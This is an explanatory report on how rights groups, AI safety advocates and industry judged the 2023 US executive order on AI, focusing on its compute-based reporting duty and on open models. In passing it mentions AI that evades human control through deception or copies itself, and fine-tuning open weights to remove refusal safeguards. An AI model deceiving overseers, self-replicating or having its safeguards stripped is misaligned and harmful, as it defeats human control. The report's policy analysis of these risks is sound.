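# How civil-rights groups, AI safety advocates and industry judged the 2023 US executive order on AI

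## The order and the groups that judged it

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He instructed US federal agencies to write safety guidelines for AI, collect reports from the companies that train the largest models, act against software that discriminates in housing and hiring, and set rules for the government's own use of AI. These had mostly been the concerns of separate groups. Civil-rights lawyers had worked for years on biased tenant screening and wrongful arrests. A newer movement worried that advanced AI could escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. The companies that made the models wanted rules they could accept. All three groups judged the order soon after Biden signed it. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

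### What an executive order is

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials who work under the president. The president writes it in the first person, as the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order?* explains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an order has the force of law only where the president acts on a power that comes from the Constitution or that Congress has delegated. Biden relied on power delegated by the Defense Production Act of 1950 when he required reports from AI companies. Most of the rest of his order directed agencies to work on guidance, studies and plans.

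A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from labor policy. George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in January 2009.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) usually states that a cabinet secretary "shall" do something by a fixed date, but sometimes a secretary need only "consider" doing it. Biden only "encouraged" independent regulatory agencies to act, because the order's definition of "agency" excludes them. These agencies, which Congress has set at some distance from the president, include the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. Claims about what the order "requires" of banks or landlords, whether made in praise or criticism,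 therefore depend on the verb used. In section 13, Biden also disclaimed any intention to create rights that a private person could enforce against the government in court.

### The eight principles and the parts of the order

Biden set out eight principles in section 2. Sections 4 to 11 each cover one, in the same sequence, which makes the order easier to navigate than its length suggests.

| Section | Principle | An example of what Biden ordered |
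|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI must be safe and secure | The Commerce Department must require reports from developers of the most powerful models within 90 days |
| 5 | The United States should promote responsible innovation and competition | The State and Homeland Security departments must speed up visas for AI experts |
| 6 | AI development should support workers | The Labor Department must publish best practices for employers within 180 days |
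| 7 | AI policy must advance equity and civil rights | The Attorney General must report on AI in criminal justice within 365 days |
| 8 | Consumers keep their legal protections when a business uses AI | The health department must set up an AI task force within 90 days |
| 9 | The government must protect privacy and civil liberties | The Office of Management and Budget must examine the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers |
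| 10 | The government must manage the risks of its own AI | The Office of Management and Budget must issue guidance to agencies within 150 days |
| 11 | The United States should lead abroad | The Commerce Department must plan international work on technical standards within 270 days |

Section 4 is the longest. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, count eight subsections in it, on subjects including testing guidelines, company reports, critical infrastructure, biological weapons, the labeling of AI-generated content and a separate memorandum on national security. The civil-rights material extends beyond section 7, so judging Biden's priorities by section length would favor security and understate civil rights. Some of that material is in the provisions on workers and patients, and a large share is in section 10, where Biden told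 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, to write minimum practices for any government AI that affects people's rights or safety.

### Models, weights, compute and red-teaming

An AI model is the part of a computer system that turns an input, such as a question or a loan application, into an output, such as an answer or a score. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers inside it. The largest language models have many billions of them. During training, a computer sets the weights by running the model on a large amount of data, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly, over and over. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the machines to run them has the working model. That is why Biden asked developers in the order to report who held the weights and how they guarded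 them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate the figure before training begins, so it gives regulators a rough early sign of which models deserve attention. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which the reporting duty applied.

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm. The order's definition covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" along with unforeseen behavior and misuse, so it includes both testing a chatbot for racial bias and testing whether it will help someone with a pathogen.

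The order uses a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", for the models that most worried its drafters. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (here, weights), works across many kinds of task, and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples of this risk. A model could help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful automated hacking, or evade human control through deception. The first two are familiar security concerns, but until recently few people outside the study of catastrophic AI risk took the third seriously.

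### What rights groups had asked for

In this report, "rights groups" means civil-rights and civil-liberties organizations and the allies who signed letters with them. These groups could hold Biden to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022. It set out five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect data privacy, come with notice and explanation, and leave people a human alternative. The Blueprint was guidance that no agency or company had to follow.

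On 3 August 2023 nine organizations asked Biden to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on every federal agency, and on contractors and recipients of federal grants. This was the main request in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, whose signers included the NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, UnidosUS and technology-policy groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. An agency would have to show that a system was effective, safe and nondiscriminatory before using it, and stop using any system that did not meet the Blueprint's principles.

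To guard against algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system unjustifiably treats a protected group worse than others, the groups wanted representative data, tests for unequal outcomes before and after launch, and an independent assessment with results in plain language. They wanted agencies to submit plans within 90 days and finish the work within a year. Police and national-security agencies would get no exemption, since biased systems can do severe harm in policing and national security, especially to immigrants and communities of color. The groups also proposed a White House council to coordinate the work, and Biden created one in section 12 of the order.

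OMB was already preparing guidance on government AI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signers wrote that neither could replace a presidential order. In their plan, the president would first impose a duty, and OMB would then give detailed instructions for carrying it out.

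Most of this concerned the government's own conduct, although private landlords and employers do much of the screening. The signatories argued that the federal government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology, so its purchasing terms affect much of the market. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in the Center for American Progress' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public* that binding rules for government would also serve as a model for private firms.

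The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) went further in its own letter the same day, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). The letter opens with past and ongoing harms: tenant-screening reports that hurt Black and Latino applicants most, hiring software that picks up stand-ins for race or sex even after its makers remove those categories, and at least five known cases in which police wrongly arrested Black men because of a false facial-recognition match. The ACLU added that intelligence agencies were using or developing AI to decide whom to watch, and that the public knew almost nothing about it. It asked Biden to apply the Blueprint's protections to police and intelligence agencies and across the private sector, and to direct civil-rights agencies to draw up enforcement plans under existing laws. It also wanted audits throughout a system's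 life, with a duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives, and wanted agencies and firms to give up systems that posed a particularly high risk of discrimination.

A company cannot measure unequal treatment by race in such audits if it does not know anyone's race. On 7 August, Upturn (2023), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked that agencies encourage or require companies in sensitive fields to collect or infer demographic data for testing, and to protect that data.

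By 5 September the coalition had grown to more than 60 organizations, including large labor unions. In the follow-up letter, the Center for American Progress (2023) and its co-signers repeated that they "would not consider it sufficient" for Biden to put the Blueprint into OMB guidance alone. A group of Democratic members of Congress then backed the request in a letter that Senator Markey's office published in October. The order could therefore be judged by an unusually clear standard: whether Biden had made the Blueprint binding, on whom, and with what exemptions.

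### What safety advocates had asked for

Safety advocates are people and organizations concerned mainly with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. By the autumn of 2023 they had issued two well-known statements, but they agreed less than the rights groups did on what a president should do.

The earlier statement is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). No pause took place. The letter also proposed policies that attracted much less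 notice: new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify AI-generated material, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Section 4 of the order contains counterparts to the tracking and watermarking proposals, but not to the pause.

The second statement was a single sentence that proposed no policy. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, scientists and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement's brevity attracted a wide range of signatories, but it also left them free to disagree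 later about every practical question. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also said that industry and governments should address the threat to human existence while they dealt with immediate harms such as misinformation.

Some safety advocates wanted licensing, a rule that a developer must get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. Five days before the signing, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute argued for licensing in a letter to congressional leaders, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). Encode Justice is a youth movement with roots in concerns about algorithmic bias, and the letter reflects those concerns. The license would depend on independent evaluation of discrimination and manipulation as well as of weapons and loss of control, and the developer would have to show that an advanced system was fair, safe and worth its risks. The two groups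 wrote that lawmakers should reject the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophe. Other researchers asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, in a letter reported on 24 October in Mukherjee's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023).

Licensing had opponents well before the order appeared. In July, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail to make anyone safer and would concentrate power in few hands. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken in favor of licensing, which did little to reassure critics who suspected that the largest firms would benefit from it.

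### What developers and trade groups had said

Companies that build large AI models had already made their own promises. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. The privacy organization EPIC lists security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and investing in cybersecurity in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). PBS noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that some of the commitments involved outside scrutiny of the companies' systems. The White House also announced in its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that an executive order was on its way.

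So the companies knew what to expect, and parts of section 4 dealt with matters on which they had already made commitments. Rights groups had no comparable assurance. The Hill's *Civil society groups urge White House*, a news report on the August letter, compared the two situations and said that without binding commitments the technology industry would largely set its own limits.

Trade groups took a harder line than the developers themselves. In Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023), from 8 August, the US Chamber of Commerce said a binding Blueprint would be overly burdensome and hard to enforce without guidance on how to carry it out. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber added that it would not help American competitiveness and would contradict the White House, which had described the Blueprint as non-binding at its launch. The point about consistency is fair, though it has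 no bearing on whether the principles are good. The complaint about missing guidance is weaker, because the rights groups had asked OMB for exactly that guidance. A month later, when the 60 organizations wrote, industry groups were still objecting on grounds of burden and competition, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023).

The camps overlap. The chief executives of three AI developers signed the extinction statement. Amazon and Meta made the voluntary commitments but also belong to NetChoice, a trade group that later attacked the order. A company's own press statement therefore doesn't fully show what it wanted from Washington.

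### From the fact sheet to the summit

The White House announced the order on 30 October with a fact sheet summarising it for the press. Biden signed it that afternoon in the East Room, before an audience that included civil-rights leaders and technology executives. The Office of the Federal Register received the signed text at 11:15 the next morning and published it on 1 November. Some people therefore reacted to the summary before they could read the order. Early news reports also relied on the fact sheet, including AIhub's *Executive order on safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), which appeared on the day of the signing.

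The speech and the text of the order differ on a central point. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and he spoke of independent test results, which sounds close to licensing. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to send the government information, including the results of red-team tests, but no official had to approve a model before its release. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, companies could report the results of tests they had run themselves. Someone who heard only the speech could therefore have welcomed or feared a power that the order did not contain.

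On 1 November OMB released its draft guidance for federal agencies, which contained most of the detail about the government's use of AI. This was the detail that mattered most to rights groups, and anyone who judged the order on Monday, 30 October, had done so without it.

The same day, the AI Safety Summit opened in the United Kingdom, running until 2 November. Vice President Kamala Harris, who had traveled there the day after the signing, represented the United States. The summit's focus on the most advanced models irritated some of the few civil-society representatives invited. In a joint statement, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, they asked governments to begin by enforcing existing law against harms that AI already causes, and insisted that companies must not "mark their own homework". The signatories included the Center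 for Democracy and Technology, which had also signed the August letter to Biden, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

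## The duty to report the largest training runs

Safety advocates valued section 4.2 more than any other part of the order, and investors and engineers who disliked the order usually attacked that section first. In that section, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to demand information from private companies, which Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* notes is unusual in an executive order.

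### Who had to report, and what

Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two duties under the Defense Production Act. One applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. The order required them to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis". They had to describe any current or planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to share red-team test results and explain what they had done to meet their safety objectives.

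NIST had 270 days to write guidance on those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, so James Broughel worried in Forbes that the duty would discourage testing. It could also have encouraged testing, because a developer that skipped the tests would have had to send the government a report with an obvious gap.

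The other duty applied to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of linked machines that can work together on one training run. They had to report where the cluster was and how much computing power it had.

In Section 4.2, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. In *Cloud Wars*, Blue and Shankar (2024) thought the order's reporting requirements were a step in the right direction but called the compute threshold an arbitrary indicator of malicious activity. This criticism was fair because, until Commerce chose other criteria, a model counted only if it needed more computation than any known model had used and was trained on one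 of the largest clusters in the world. A criminal who rented a few hundred chips to adapt an existing model would not have appeared in these reports.

### The three compute thresholds

Biden directed the Commerce secretary to define which models and clusters had to be reported, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary also had to update the definition regularly. The order set three interim thresholds so that reporting could begin before the definition was ready.

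| What had to be reported | Interim threshold | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | None |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training | None |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second | Machines in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

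The thresholds for models are total numbers of operations, while the threshold for clusters is a speed, measured in operations per second. Some early reactions confused the two. CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, gave the main threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which is a million times the cluster threshold. Bindu Reddy, the head of the AI company Abacus.AI, equated 10²⁶ operations with a speed of 0.1 exaflops, which is a thousandth of the cluster threshold.

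The threshold for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, is a thousand times lower than the general one. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a company that used as much computation to train a model on DNA would have had to report it. One reader made this comparison in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger worried about catastrophic AI risk, reproduced in *On the Executive Order* (2023), his close reading of the whole text.

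Katie Link of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, feared that the order would hold back biological research and open science. She argued that the hardest part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work, not the design. Reporting a model is a small burden for a large firm, but much smaller developers could also reach the lower threshold for biological models, and the order does not make clear whether all of them must report. The duty applies only to "companies", so it does not clearly cover a university laboratory. The definition of a dual-use foundation model also requires tens of billions of parameters, which would exclude a small biological model, yet the interim threshold applies to "any model" trained with enough computation.

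### How large a run of 10²⁶ operations is

A cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10²⁰ operations per second at full theoretical speed. It would therefore reach the reporting threshold for models in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

It would need only 52 minutes to repeat the training of GPT-3.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that AI developers most wanted in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold would contain about 100,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours.

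Other figures circulated widely in the days after the signing. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, wrote that regulation began at 50,000 H100s, or 1.5 million at a higher precision, and at 414 million hours of training. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, also estimated 50,000 chips, or 25,000 with "sparse operations". These numbers all follow from the same thresholds, but they differ because people assumed different speeds for the chip.

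| Assumed speed of one H100, in operations per second | Type of arithmetic | Chips in a cluster at the threshold | Chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 × 10¹³ | 32-bit | 1.5 million | 414 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 16-bit | 100,000 | 28 million |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8-bit, or 16-bit with sparsity | 50,000 | 14 million |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ | 8-bit with sparsity | 25,000 | 7 million |

A chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Its rated speed doubles again with sparsity, which means skipping some of the weights that equal zero. Doshi's post used one speed to get 50,000 chips and another, thirty times slower, to get 414 million hours for the training run. At the first speed, the run takes 14 million hours. A forum post, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, made a smaller error of the same kind by pairing 28 million hours with 50,000 chips.

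The forum post's estimate of around $50 million for such a run is too low. It works out to about $1.80 per chip-hour if the chips run at full theoretical speed, but real training runs fall well short of that. At 40 percent of full speed, the run would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $125 million at the same hourly price. OpenAI had indicated that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. The article concluded that only a handful of organizations outside government could train a model large enough to trigger the duty.

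GPT-4 itself was below the threshold. The research organization Epoch estimated that OpenAI had used about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, as Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported. Open models were much further below it. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, the size of the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, this gives

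6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations,

which is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

The administration intended the reporting threshold to apply to future models. A senior official told reporters that it would not cover any system then on the market, CIO Dive reported. Officials expected it to cover the next generation of models, according to the November 2023 newsletter of CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University.

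### Why safety advocates welcomed it

The Center for AI Safety put the reporting duty first in its summary of the order. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* said the duty would give the White House "visibility" into how companies developed AI and managed its risks. Before the order, the government learned about a training run only if the company chose to talk about it. Section 4.2 required companies to report planned runs too, so officials could learn of an unusually large model before it was trained.

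Mowshowitz considered the thresholds the most important part of the document. He called them reasonable and conservative, and thought a lower figure would have provoked more resistance. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was pleasantly surprised that the White House had kept a compute threshold. He expected many people to argue that government should regulate only particular uses of AI. He considered a threshold the light-touch approach because it would apply only to the few laboratories that might build extremely capable general systems.

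Safety advocates also cared about the order's wording. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model lists loss of human control beside biological weapons and hacking, and self-replication is among the four subjects on which companies had to report their tests. Mowshowitz called most of the definition excellent and particularly liked that it covers a model someone could easily modify to make it dangerous. The definition also covers models with safeguards, so a company could not escape it by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Mowshowitz regretted that the order's statement of purpose does not mention existential risk, and he thought the minimum number of parameters might one day exclude a smaller model that was still dangerous.

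A commenter in an online discussion among people worried about AI risk argued that the order would also help lawmakers who wanted stricter rules. Terms such as "model weights" and "dual-use foundation model" were now defined in a federal document, so those lawmakers would no longer have to begin by explaining what a training run was.

The Future of Life Institute called the order a "major first step towards regulation" in its newsletter for that month, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*. In the same issue, it promoted its open letter with Encode Justice in favor of licensing. In March, the institute had also asked for a pause on the largest training runs, a much stronger measure than a duty to report them.

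### What happened after a company reported

Safety advocates mainly worried that a company could report a dangerous model and then carry on. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report it and describe the safety precautions, but can do what they want. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the duty did not require companies to adopt adequate safety practices, and called for binding commitments that would stop them from releasing unsafe systems. Mowshowitz also saw a risk that people would mistake the order for real action and that it would take the place of stronger measures.

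Members of the administration encouraged that mistake. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce secretary, told CNBC the day after the signing that companies would have to disclose their precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough". Section 4.2 set no standard for that judgment and no penalty if a model did badly.

Experts disagreed about what would happen after a bad report. Helen Toner of CSET told Henshall that it was "totally unclear". Hammond expected the government to block the model's release or order the company to delete it, since the Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers in matters of national security. Biden's executive order did not claim that power, and whether the act would support its use is a separate legal question.

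Toner still thought the reports were worthwhile. Companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, so she thought the government could reasonably demand to know more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who favor open models and are critical of licensing, wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* (2023) that the reports, taken together, could help the government understand the risks. They also noted that a registry of models might become a step toward licensing.

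### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, objected that compute is a poor measure of risk. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, gave the example that someone could download a program that detects objects in images, train it to classify people by ethnicity, and use it to control a robot dog with a gun mounted on it. Fan argued that this system might need fewer than 100 million parameters and that no compute threshold would catch it.

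Some supporters of the order conceded part of this. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, told Henshall that compute is a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, but said that experts did not yet know how else to define a sufficiently dangerous model. A model's capabilities can be measured only once it exists, which is too late for a duty to report planned training. Hammond made the same point about general-purpose models, whose abilities are hard to predict and which therefore have no single "use" to regulate.

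Any compute threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research group, later compared such thresholds to speed limits in comments to a California working group, arguing that nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour but governments still need a number. This is a fair defense of a threshold that decides only who must report. The red-team results in the report were supposed to show whether the model was dangerous. Fan's killer robot example shows a real gap in the duty, but it doesn't make reports on the largest models useless.

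A more serious problem is that developers can learn to get the same performance with less compute. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Henshall that the threshold could encourage companies to do this, especially if they feared that reporting would expose trade secrets. *What the executive order means for openness in AI* similarly warns of a two-tier system, in which some developers stay below the threshold to avoid burdensome reporting.

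Efficiency did improve quickly, though probably more because of competition and the price of chips than because of the order. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. So the critics were right that a fixed number would miss more and more capable models over time. The order required Commerce to revise the number, and safety advocates would have wanted it lowered.

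### Rules for models or for applications

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, wanted rules for the "application layer", meaning the products that people build with AI. He wrote that laws should make applications safe, fair and transparent, but that a reporting duty based on compute would stifle innovation and open models. upcarta, a site that collects posts by public figures, dates his post to 31 October and Fan's endorsement to 1 November. Fan thought that AI products in health care or self-driving cars should have to meet strict requirements and even pass audits.

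This is close to the tests and audits that rights groups had requested in August. Those groups had no particular interest in how much computation went into a system. Ng and Fan did not endorse the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but they also thought rules should depend on what a system does to people.

Application rules are harder to write for a general model, which may be used in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow. Jeremie Harris, who works on AI security, told Canadian legislators that regulating such a model one use at a time was a losing game of whac-a-mole, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He argued that the most extreme risks come from the model itself. Harris still wanted application rules for other risks, and pointed out that Biden's order used both approaches.

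Mowshowitz also argued that a regulator who wanted to stop dangerous uses of a powerful general model would have to monitor what everyone asked it to do, which is far more intrusive than asking a few companies about their training runs. If the model's weights are public, even the developer can't monitor those requests.

Whether it is better to regulate models or applications depends on the harm. When a landlord uses software to reject applicants, a rule can apply to the landlord and the software company because both make identifiable decisions about identifiable people. When a chatbot gives someone useful advice about a pathogen, there may be no business between the developer and the user, and only the developer can test the model beforehand. Biden's order also covered applications at length, in its provisions on housing, credit, health and government services, so Ng's objection is weaker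 against it than against an order that regulated only models. Many of those provisions, however, called only for guidance.

### Cheaper computing and growing paperwork

Ng also warned that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". As computing gets cheaper, small companies without large compliance departments would reach a threshold that only the largest companies could reach in 2023. Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, thought the government was heading at an exponential rate toward regulating private individuals' computing.

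A pocket watch that could perform a training run above the reporting threshold is a long way off, since a single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The concern that the duty will extend to small companies is more realistic. The article on JD Supra put the growth in computing power per dollar at tenfold every few years. On that trend, a run that cost $125 million in 2023 would cost $12.5 million after one tenfold improvement and $1.25 million after two, which a well-funded startup could afford.

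Ng expected a training run of 10²⁶ operations to become ordinary as computing got cheaper. The order's drafters foresaw this and told the Commerce secretary to keep the thresholds up to date. Raising the threshold would have relieved small companies, but Mowshowitz doubted that it would soon be safe. Training methods were improving, so each operation was producing more capability, and he thought a run of the same size would become more dangerous. His view is compatible with Ng's, because such a run could become both more common and more dangerous.

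Ng also predicted that governments' reporting requirements would tend to become more burdensome over time. Several founders and economists agreed, and some compared the order to research ethics boards, which began with a reasonable purpose and grew into a heavy burden on scientists. Mowshowitz was unusually sympathetic because he thinks much regulation in other fields has grown this way, but he saw little to fear in the duty itself. He argued that any company able to pay for such a training run could also cover the cost of describing it, and that one unable to assemble the information was probably not taking adequate precautions.

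The Commerce Department imposed the first reporting requirements on schedule, and by February 2024 developers of the most powerful systems had to send it their safety test results, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. On 11 September 2024, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would have to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

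The proposal kept 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for models. It also settled part of the confusion over chip speeds by excluding sparsity from the calculation for clusters. This had become a practical matter because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster of 100,000 H100s running in Memphis that month. Its speed was almost exactly at the cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit.

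Comments on the proposal were divided. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice supported the rule because it would give the order's duties a clear structure.

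Other groups concerned with advanced AI asked for more. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* recommended stronger requirements so that the government could prepare for threats to national security and public safety. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could report directly to the government. This would have addressed a weakness of the original duty, which made the government rely on what each company said about itself.

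Ng was therefore right that a reporting duty attracts demands for more reporting. It is less clear whether the burden had grown, because the order already required information "on an ongoing basis" and a quarterly schedule is one way to define that. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. The federal duty ended within fifteen months, which does not fit the theory that regulation keeps growing.

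### The 10²⁶ line after the order

The threshold had little time to have an effect before the order was revoked. Epoch had found that the compute used to train leading models was doubling about every six months. At that pace, a model trained with five times as much compute as GPT-4 should have appeared about 14 months after it, in mid-2024. The first publicly released models that outside researchers estimate to be above 10²⁶ operations came later. One of them was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Epoch estimated that Grok 3's training compute was four to five times the threshold. Most of that training took place while the order was in force, so the duty to report planned and ongoing runs would have applied to it.

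Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two thresholds.

California and New York later wrote the Biden order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more operations than that, and it counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Both laws impose duties beyond reporting and reserve their main obligations for large developers, which partly addresses Ng's concern about small companies. The commenter who expected the order's vocabulary to make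 later laws easier to write was largely right.

In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding software flaws, Trump signed an order inviting leading developers to share their models with the government voluntarily. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, called it a reasonable compromise and accepted that the cybersecurity risk was legitimate. In 2023 he had complained that Biden was distorting AI "through the lens of security", yet automated hacking was one of the three dangers in Biden's definition. The Future of Life Institute also welcomed Trump's order, but its president, Anthony Aguirre, said in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

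## Open models, competition and the power of large firms

The reporting duty applied equally to open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and to models that a company keeps on its own servers. Biden ordered a study of open models but did not restrict their publication. Even so, many startup founders and investors accused him of handing AI to a few large companies. Several progressive groups feared the same companies but thought he had done too little to restrain them.

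### What Biden ordered on open weights and competition

In section 4.6 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden recognized that open weights bring "substantial benefits to innovation" but also "substantial security risks", and the risk he named was the removal of safeguards. Developers usually train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the model a little further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

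Biden gave the commerce secretary 270 days to consult the public and send him a report. The report had to cover what harm people could do by fine-tuning open models, what open weights contributed to research (including safety research), and which voluntary, regulatory or international measures might manage the risks. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises on telecommunications and internet policy.

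Biden's language on competition was broad, but his instructions were mostly weak. In section 2 of the order, he promised to stop unlawful collusion and address the risk that dominant firms would use their chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors. In section 5.3, he told every agency working on AI policy to promote competition "as appropriate". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, is independent of the president, so he only encouraged it to consider whether to use its powers.

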